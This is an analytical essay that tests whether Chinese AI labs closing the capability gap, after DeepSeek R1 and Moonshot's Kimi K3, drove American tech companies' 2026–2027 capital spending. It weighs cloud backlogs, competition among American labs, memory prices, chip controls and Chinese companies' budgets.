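Meta raised at least the bottom of its range on all six calls where it updated an existing plan. Alphabet raised its plan on four of the six and Amazon on three. Meta's $2.5 billion increase after K3 is therefore almost no evidence that K3 affected its spending. Meta also added the same amount in October 2026, when K3 had fallen to ninth place.

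The six updates fit the claim on average. The combined plan rose by about 7% when the lead had been narrowing and by about 3% when it had been widening. But this difference comes entirely from the two July updates, since the only other update after a narrowing, in April 2026, raised the plan by about 3%. By July companies probably know much better what their suppliers can deliver before the end of the year, which would make July increases larger whatever happened in China. Part of the July 2026 increase also reflects memory prices. If we leave out Amazon's $20 billion, that increase shrinks from 7% to about 3%.

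The first plans for each year involve much more money, and they suggest the opposite. Right after R1, the three companies planned to spend 35% more than in the previous year. A year later, after American labs had been pulling ahead for five months, the companies planned to spend 69% more, an increase of more than $200 billion. Meta had told investors in October 2025, while the lead was widening, that its 2026 spending would be "notably larger".

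The 2026 plans might be a delayed response to R1, since building takes about two years. But if a response can come at any time within two years, and the lead switches between growing and shrinking every few months, almost any increase in spending would fit the claim.

Comparing totals from different articles can also suggest an effect where there is none. In the last days of April 2026, Financial Express put the four companies' plans for the year at $650 billion, Mint at more than $670 billion and Business Standard at up to $725 billion. This $75 billion spread is twice the whole increase in July. The highest figure is the sum of the top of each company's range, and the others probably rest on older guidance or narrower definitions.

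### October 2026

By the time the companies reported their third-quarter results, American labs had widened their lead in points. If a narrowing gap had driven the July increases, we might expect some companies to cut their plans once it widened. Alphabet and Amazon kept their plans unchanged, Meta raised the low end of its planned spending by another $5 billion, and only Microsoft's fell.

Microsoft's cut to its 2026 plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion, was probably a matter of timing. The company had forecast more than $50 billion of capital spending for the quarter to September but spent $45.2 billion because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. That shortfall of about $5 billion is as large as the cut.

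Ashkenazi repeated that Alphabet's spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). She had said the same in July, when she described it as something Alphabet had already told investors, so the intention almost certainly predates K3. Pichai called the investment long-term planning rather than a short-term allocation of resources, according to 聯合新聞網's *財報不如預期加上自由現金流轉負 Alphabet股價重挫* (2026). If he is right, a model release that changes the ranking for a few months should have little effect on Alphabet's building plans, though it might affect server orders.

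Investors' reactions to Alphabet's results haven't matched the changes in its spending plans either. Its shares rose about 7% in late trading in April, when it raised its plan by $5 billion. They fell by more than 3% in July, when it raised the plan by $15 billion, and by more than 10% in October, when it left its 2026 plan unchanged. The October fall had several causes. Profit and advertising revenue were lower than analysts expected, and Alphabet had lost $8.7 billion on its equity investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). It had also spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, and had sold $12.4 billion of new shares and $28.7 billion of bonds during the quarter.

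CNA describes investors as worried both that companies were spending too much and that they would fall behind if they spent too little, so Alphabet couldn't count on pleasing them by cutting. On the day of the results, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, and Pichai told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier". Alphabet still kept its forecast of a large spending increase in 2027.

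### Plans for 2027

Companies order servers late, so 2027 is the first year for which they will order most of their servers after K3. But they had chosen most of the buildings much earlier, and Amazon's customers had reserved most of its 2027 capacity by July. Jassy called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking". For Amazon, 2028 may be the first year in which K3 could change spending much.

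Meta has more freedom to adjust. In July, Li declined to give a figure for 2027. She said Meta wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027 but was keeping its plans for 2028 flexible. Microsoft can also adjust quickly, since servers and other short-lived equipment made up about three-quarters of its capital spending in the quarter to September, up from two-thirds the quarter before. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft would slow those purchases if demand changed.

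A large increase in 2027 wouldn't show that K3 had an effect, because some increase would occur even if spending stayed at its late-2026 pace. If Alphabet spends $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and holds that pace, it will spend $252–292 billion in 2027, roughly 30–40% more than in 2026. Growth at the old trend of 70% a year would bring 2027 spending to about $340 billion.

Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is about 59% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, though the like-for-like increase would be smaller if the bank's figure also includes Oracle. Even then, spending would grow more slowly than it did before R1, when Chinese labs were not yet a major concern. The bank also estimates that the companies would spend about $163 billion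 more than they bring in, which would make them depend more on lenders.

The companies will probably publish their first full plans for 2027 in January and February 2027. Growth well above 70% would be hard to explain by the old trend alone, and it would be stronger evidence for the claim if Alphabet and Meta, which want to lead, raised their budgets faster than Amazon and Microsoft. Other causes would still be hard to rule out, because K3 will be about six months old by then and the American labs that have overtaken it since August will have given the same companies their own reasons to spend.

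## Customers, American rivals and supply as causes of spending

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about 66% more on capital projects in 2024 than in 2023. Chinese labs' lag behind American ones peaked in May 2024, at 14 months on Epoch AI's index. In 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the three companies' spending grew by about 68%. They evidently had strong reasons to build before Chinese labs came close. The most likely reasons are customers' orders and competition among American companies, while shortages of chips, memory and power limited how fast anyone could build.

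### Orders from customers

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had a backlog of $678 billion, Google Cloud had $514 billion, and Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had $496 billion. The total, about $1.7 trillion, is more than twice what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026. Google expects to count just over half of its backlog as revenue within 24 months, and Microsoft expects to count about 30% within 12 months, according to remarks that UncoverAlpha reproduces.

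Contracts like these can justify a data centre whoever has the best model. Amazon says that customers now commit to most of its AI capacity for at least five years, and that it expects to recover the cost of the servers sooner than that. Customers will still owe Amazon the money even though the ranking of models will change many times in those five years.

Customers can also change models without leaving Amazon, because its Bedrock service runs models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Amazon's Andy Jassy thinks that six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers will use several (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026). Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier (Observer, *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing*, 2026).

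Chinese models account for only a small part of what American businesses pay for AI, although some companies have switched a lot of work to them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026). But the same article cites a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of nearly 400 heads of AI at American companies, in which open models received only 4% of model spending. Chinese developers received 89% of that, or about 3.6% of the total.

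The companies' October reports were mixed. AWS's backlog grew by $82 billion in three months, to $578 billion, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy said customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and he expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google's cloud revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. But Microsoft's backlog slipped to $677 billion, and Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that the value of newly signed contracts was 12% lower than a year before.

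Amazon's spending has followed its orders much more closely than its sales. AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than the $65 billion it added a year earlier. Its sales grew by 35%, while its backlog of orders more than doubled over the year. Jeremy Roberts, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer that Amazon's margins could suffer if growth slows.

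Microsoft fits this pattern less well. It spent twice as much cash on property and equipment in the quarter to September as a year before, just as its backlog stopped growing. The money probably went to capacity for contracts it had already signed. If orders set budgets, Microsoft's spending should grow more slowly than Amazon's in 2027 unless new contracts pick up, whatever Chinese labs release.

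### The labs' share of the backlogs

Many of the orders come from labs that are themselves racing. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% to $678 billion in the year to June 2026, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, other customers' orders grew to about $461 billion, which leaves roughly $217 billion, or 32% of the backlog, for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had some orders in 2025, its share in 2026 was larger.

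The estimates for all three companies are from the investment bank Jefferies, as cited in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* The table's last column gives contracts at their full value, mostly from a tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The Anthropic figures for Google and Microsoft are minimum payments from Anthropic's November prospectus, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

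| | Backlog, June 2026 | Share from OpenAI and Anthropic (Jefferies) | Known contracts with the two labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $496 billion | 45–50% | $248 billion |
| Google Cloud | $514 billion | 40% | At least $121 billion (Anthropic only) |
| Microsoft | $678 billion | 30–40% | $250 billion (OpenAI) and $45 billion (Anthropic) |

Jefferies' percentages imply that OpenAI and Anthropic account for $630–725 billion of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google backlogs, or about 40%. Known contracts roughly match this for Amazon and Microsoft, although the companies have already delivered part of them. At Google, Anthropic's minimum commitment covers only about 24% of the backlog, so the rest of Jefferies' 40% would have to come from OpenAI or from Anthropic orders above that minimum.

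The labs matter much less to the cloud companies' current sales. Jefferies estimates that in the second quarter of 2026 they brought in about 6% of revenue at AWS, 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 45% at Google Cloud Platform. Microsoft told investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in yearly cloud revenue, which includes office software, came from customers other than frontier labs. The remaining tenth, which came from the labs, equals about a fifth of Azure's revenue, close to Jefferies' estimate.

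The labs account for a small part of Amazon's sales but almost half of its future orders. Amazon could accurately describe its existing business as broad demand from ordinary companies, even though much of what it is now building is for two customers.

It is also unclear how firm the orders are. Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean points out that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. OpenAI has not published the cancellation terms of most of its contracts. The cloud companies also fund some of the demand themselves, since Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

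Customers other than the frontier labs still matter. They accounted for all of the growth in Microsoft's backlog between March and June 2026, and 25% growth on several hundred billion dollars is a lot of new business. But it would not sustain 70% annual growth in capital spending for long.

### Competition among American companies

Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the next frontier would take a much larger model and that Google had begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* quotes him as saying that Google needed to improve at coding, including coding by AI agents. The companies Google had to catch there were probably American, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' index that month.

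*Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Pichai's edited opening remarks from six days after Kimi K3's release, doesn't mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it doesn't mention OpenAI or Anthropic either. Counting how often executives bring up China on these calls is therefore a poor test of what worries them.

Jassy came closer to naming competition as a motive. According to 鲍, he said in October that Amazon had to invest to keep its leading position, but he was talking about AWS's lead in cloud computing. The companies that could take that lead are Microsoft and Google.

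Companies are more candid in prospectuses than on earnings calls, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It also said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could favour their own models over Claude. The three companies have some power to do so, since sales through their clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

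Anthropic's prospectus presents China mainly as a source of legal and security risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the relevant passages, which cover export controls, limits on serving customers linked to China, data rules, the supply of chips from Taiwan, and a cyberattack that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-backed group. In two passages about competition, Anthropic warns that companies in less regulated countries could move faster and that distillation could let others sell similar products for less. Anthropic therefore treats Chinese labs as competitors, but it cites them as a reason to worry about regulation and copying, not as a reason to buy more compute. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of, so even these passages are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's executives are.

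Competition with other American labs is a better reason to keep spending. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, and no American lab has kept the best model for long. A lab that skipped one generation to save money could lose most of its revenue to another American lab within a year, even if the best Chinese model were two years behind. When several American labs are already level, the simple contest model also predicts that they spend no more when a Chinese lab catches up.

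Chinese labs might still matter at the cheaper end of the market, where Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But competition there mainly affects prices, and pressure on prices can make a lab more careful about spending as easily as less careful.

### What suppliers can deliver

Almost everyone who buys AI computing reports a shortage. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware, and it expects compute availability to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. Google has been renting capacity from other companies, including SpaceX, until its own is ready, although this lowers its margins, according to StatementDog's summary of its July call. Mark Zuckerberg told investors the same month that Meta was getting many offers for its compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for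 it".

Memory chips are scarce enough to affect other industries. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in the quarter to September, and Freedom Bunker blames soaring memory prices for a collapse in the PC market. Power is another constraint, since data centres often wait for grid connections.

If supply is the limit, a company that suddenly wants more compute can't get much more of it that year, but it can still spend more. Suppose suppliers can deliver only 100 servers this year at any price, and cloud companies have budgeted $10 million for them. If a Chinese release makes the companies willing to spend 10% more, they bid up the price and pay $11 million for the same 100 servers. The shortage is therefore a better argument against a rapid increase in compute than against a rapid increase in spending.

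A shortage also makes it easier to cut orders than to raise them. A company can slow its server purchases within months, and other buyers would take the chips, but to buy more it has to find a supplier with spare output and a building with spare power, which may take a year or two. If a cheap Chinese model had convinced American companies that they were building too much, we would expect cuts within a quarter or two, but if it had frightened them into building more, we might see little increase for a year. The steady budgets after Kimi K3 are therefore better evidence against the view that cheap rivals shrink spending than against the claim that close rivals raise it.

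### Which companies raised spending most

If a narrowing gap speeds up spending, the companies that most want the best model should raise their budgets fastest. Meta and Google want their own models at the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft seem to care less about owning the best one, and Roberts told Observer that he had seen little of Amazon's Nova models in his own work.

The table shows how fast each company's capital spending grew. The 2026 figures use the midpoint of each company's guidance. Amazon's figure compares its $220 billion plan with the $128 billion it spent in 2025 on the same cash basis (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

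| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | Cloud revenue growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 65% | 74% | 117% | 103% |
| Meta | 39% | 85% | 94% | – |
| Amazon | – | 61% | 72% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 85% | 55% | 44% | 48% (Azure) |

At first sight, the pattern of spending growth fits the claim well. Alphabet and Meta raised spending faster than Amazon and Microsoft in both 2025 and 2026. In 2024, when Chinese labs were further behind, Microsoft's spending grew fastest among the three companies with figures for that year.

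Competition among American companies, starting with OpenAI, is a simpler explanation that also fits the timing. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, sped up its building in 2023, while Google and Meta started later and have been catching up with American competitors since. The 2026 figures also fit customer demand as a cause, because Google's cloud revenue grew more than twice as fast as Amazon's or Microsoft's. With demand growing that fast, Google would have needed to build quickly regardless of Chinese competition.

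Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by customer demand, because the company built its data centres mainly for its own use and still plans to almost double its spending. Zuckerberg's wish for "sovereignty" over Meta's models is a strong motive to keep competing. But he wants to avoid depending on any outside lab, American or Chinese, and Meta barely changed its spending plan after K3.

Amazon and Microsoft account for about $144 billion, or 45%, of the $320 billion that the four companies plan to add in 2026. Fear of losing the lead in models probably can't directly explain much of their share.

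### How China could still matter through the labs

Chinese competition could still raise spending indirectly, through customers' orders. If Anthropic or OpenAI orders much more compute from Amazon because it fears Moonshot, Amazon can truthfully tell investors that it is building to meet demand. Amazon's executives would have no reason to mention China, and might not know that it had played a part.

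Anthropic's accounts don't rule out such an effect. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the company's compute goes to research and internal use, which is the part a lab worried about a rival would most likely increase. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

The largest contracts all came before K3, and their dates fit the reply only partly. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft in October 2025, while American labs were widening their lead. It agreed to buy another $100 billion from AWS in February 2026, and Anthropic made its $110 billion deal with Amazon that April, when the lead was shrinking. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026, which would have been enough to make it look for more capacity.

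After K3, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose 9%, from $252.5 billion in the draft prospectus that CNA described in September to $276.2 billion in November. Its total commitments, which include leases outside the big clouds, grew much more, from $518 billion to $895 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same items. Some of the growth could be a delayed response to K3, but it could also be a response to OpenAI's new models or to Anthropic's sales, which grew 45% in the third quarter, according to TechCentral.ie.

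The two labs account for about 40% of the three cloud companies' backlogs, which allows a rough estimate of how large the effect on those companies could be. If both labs use two-thirds of their compute for research, as Anthropic does, their research accounts for about 27% of all orders. In the two-firm contest, a leader spends about a third more when a rival short of chips doubles its effective spending. If the labs responded that strongly and spent all of the increase on research compute, total orders would rise by about 9%. At the old trend of 70% a year, capital spending grows that much in two months.

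In the simple models, the largest response was the 78% jump when the leader in a two-round race loses its lead. That would raise orders by about 21%, or a little over four months of ordinary growth. These figures leave out the research that Google and Meta do for themselves, which would add to the total. They also assume that each lab is racing only a Chinese rival, although OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other than either is to Moonshot.

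## Whether total AI investment grows or only moves

If fear of Moonshot did make Anthropic order more compute, the chips might otherwise have gone to another buyer, or the extra money might only push up prices. Either way, American budgets would rise and the world would have no more AI computers than before. Total AI investment also depends on Chinese companies, whose budgets have recently grown faster than American ones.

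### Chinese budgets

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about 127 billion yuan a year. The next month its chairman, Joe Tsai, warned that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were over-investing. By November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was talking about "aggressive" investment and saw little risk of an AI bubble in the next three years, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*.

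Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, almost exactly the planned pace. It then nearly doubled that pace, spending 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August to help pay for data centres, and in September set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

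Tencent, the games company that owns the messaging app WeChat, started later and sped up more. Tencent (2025) reported capital spending of 13.0 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. It spent 52.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 176% more than a year earlier, and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, so its figures come from leaks. In May 2026 it was raising its 2026 spending plan from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), partly because of memory prices, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the title uses Singapore dollars) gives a preliminary figure of up to US$70 billion for 2026 and perhaps US$100 billion for 2027. Banks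 were reportedly preparing to lend ByteDance $29.6 billion in September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar. Alibaba's first figure covers the year to March 2026, and its second extends its April–September pace to a full year. Tencent's 2026 figure assumes that its fourth quarter matches its third, as the company told investors to expect.

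| | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 25 | 30–70 | 20–180% |
| Alibaba | 19 | 35 | 88% |
| Tencent | 12 | 37 | 213% |
| Three Chinese companies | 56 | 102–142 | 84–156% |
| Four American companies | 416 | 720–740 | 73–78% |

The Chinese companies' spending is growing faster, but they are adding $46–86 billion in 2026 while the American companies add more than $300 billion. Including Baidu, the search company, would probably not change this comparison much. Its operations generated only 2.8 billion yuan of cash in the September quarter, although Baidu (2026) reported 94% growth in revenue from AI cloud infrastructure.

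Most of this spending came after success with models, but that success was largely at other companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are far smaller than Tencent or ByteDance, did much to narrow the gap. Customer demand is a more direct reason to build. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53% in the year to September 2026, and Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35%.

### What chip controls prevented

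Chip supply also affected the timing. The US restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and partly relaxed the rule later that year. Tencent's spending fell between the two changes, and it said at the time that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The controls therefore probably cut Chinese budgets in 2025.

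In 2026, US chip restrictions seem to have reduced how much computing power Chinese companies got for their money more than they reduced the companies' budgets. In November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent said training its next model would take longer under the new rules, but that it still expected capital spending to stay at its peak through 2027 and fall from 2028. Tencent's cloud services can run on Chinese chips.

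Those chips are weaker, and there are few of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year would give China more compute than it could make on its own until 2028 or 2029.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of Huawei's own sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. This is one indication of what Chinese chips deliver, the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

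Ke Yan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the spending gap between the two countries is narrower than it looks, because building in China is cheaper. If other Chinese sites resemble Huawei's, they would have to cost half as much per megawatt as OpenAI's to match its compute per dollar. ByteDance can avoid some of this disadvantage by building abroad, as with its $25 billion project in Thailand, but the November rules make that harder.

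In the simple contest model, adding a fourth equal rival raises total spending, but the other three each spend less. In practice, total spending has risen, but the American companies have not cut theirs.

### What a larger budget buys

If a company raises its budget by 20% while component prices rise by 15%, it can buy only about 4% more equipment (1.20/1.15 ≈ 1.04). Microsoft faced a price rise of about this size in 2026. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of a $190 billion plan, according to PWS's *AI memory crunch sends storage stocks higher*. At the old prices the plan would have cost about $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15%. The plan was 61% larger than the $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025, but only about 40% larger at constant prices.

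For a single company, the extra 20% is still worth having, because if prices were going to rise anyway, its old budget would have bought 13% less equipment than before.

The result is different if a Chinese release leads every buyer to spend more at once, because together they push up prices. How much more equipment they get depends on the elasticity of supply, s, roughly the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If total spending is multiplied by B, the amount of equipment is multiplied by B to the power s/(1+s). The table shows the effect of a 20% rise in everyone's budget.

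| Elasticity of supply (s) | Rise in prices | Rise in equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% |

Memory was probably near the top of this table in 2026, since its makers could not quickly add factories. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the main working memory in computers, would rise 55–60% in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Its forecast for the fourth quarter was 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Supply does eventually respond, and TrendForce expects new factories to help raise combined output of server DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, the fast type built into AI chips, by 27% in 2027.

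Part of the American increase in spending reflects higher prices. In early 2026, Business Insider's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks* estimated that the big companies would spend $237 billion on data-centre memory in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025, and that price rises accounted for $98 billion of the difference. Without that $98 billion, the four companies' planned spending would grow by 50–54% in 2026 instead of 73–78%. The effect of price rises could be larger, because other components also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's B200 chips to cost up to 20% more by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30 percent of hyperscaler spending this year* (2026).

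Forecasters disagree about memory's share of spending. SemiAnalysis put it at about 8% in 2023 and 2024 and 30% in 2026. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* also gives about 30% for 2026, rising to 36% in 2027, while TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027.

The difference matters a great deal for 2027, when TrendForce expects total spending to rise by 50%. Under its shares, memory would account for $47 of every $100 spent in 2026 and $102 of the corresponding $150 in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48, or about 9%. Under Deloitte's shares, it would rise by 37%. TrendForce's shares look too high, since Deloitte estimates that memory makes up only about a quarter of the component cost of high-end AI server racks, and capital spending also pays for buildings. Ordinary servers and storage use relatively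 more memory, though, which could close part of the gap.

Companies can also buy earlier when they expect prices to rise. The research firm Dell'Oro reported that some buyers had moved purchases forward to avoid higher prices later in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). That raises spending in one year and reduces it in the next.

Companies may also pay long before the machines arrive. Tencent's free cash flow in the September quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for compute, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan, slightly more than its capital spending for the quarter.

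### Chips, money and power from other uses

Some of the extra memory for AI came out of the supply for consumer products. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that in late 2026 memory makers were still moving production from phones to servers, smartphone output was shrinking, and computer brands were putting smaller drives in mainstream laptops to save money.

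In other parts of the supply chain, AI companies have almost no buyers outside AI left to displace. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Until suppliers expand, an AI company that wants more of either has to take it from another AI company.

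China and the US also compete for the same chip production capacity. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours export controls, argues that the US loses more computing power than China gains whenever Nvidia makes an H200 for China, because the same capacity could produce a newer and better chip. If so, a Chinese order could increase global AI spending while reducing the world's total computing power.

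The clearest transfer of capacity between labs is Anthropic's rental of all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI had already built, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site.

Labs can keep growing for some years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the top American labs together used less than half. If the two quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. A lab that fears a Chinese rival could therefore increase its orders sharply without raising the world total, as long as other buyers have chips to give up.

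Open-weight models mostly change who gets paid, because a company that switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 will often still rent chips from the same clouds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

It is harder to tell whether AI has taken money from other investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI also projected that the big companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so AI spending is more likely to affect other borrowers from then on. Power shortages probably delay data centres more than they take power from existing users.

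### Installed compute

The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while the big American companies' capital spending rose by about 70%. Compute can grow faster than spending because chips improve, so each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. Together, the higher spending and better chips would increase newly installed compute about 2.2-fold, which explains most of that year's 2.7-fold increase.

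The same calculation for 2026 has to allow for higher prices. If spending grows by 75%, chips improve by 30% and component prices rise by 15%, the amount of new compute would still roughly double (1.75 × 1.3 / 1.15 = 1.98). In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of compute had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending has also grown, but more slowly. Some signs of a slowdown in compute growth were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

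Some of the spending on memory also buys capacity that this measure leaves out, because it counts only a chip's arithmetic operations. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for operations.

Compute growth has not followed the capability gap. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, while China's lag was widening. They have grown more slowly since 2024, and the 2.5-fold trend covers the periods before and after R1. This is evidence against R1 having a large effect on the world's compute, but it can't rule out a small one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of the estimates a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction, so a 10% increase would not show up. It is too early to look for an effect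 of Kimi K3, because Moonshot released it in July 2026, the month Nvidia's latest quarter in the data ended.
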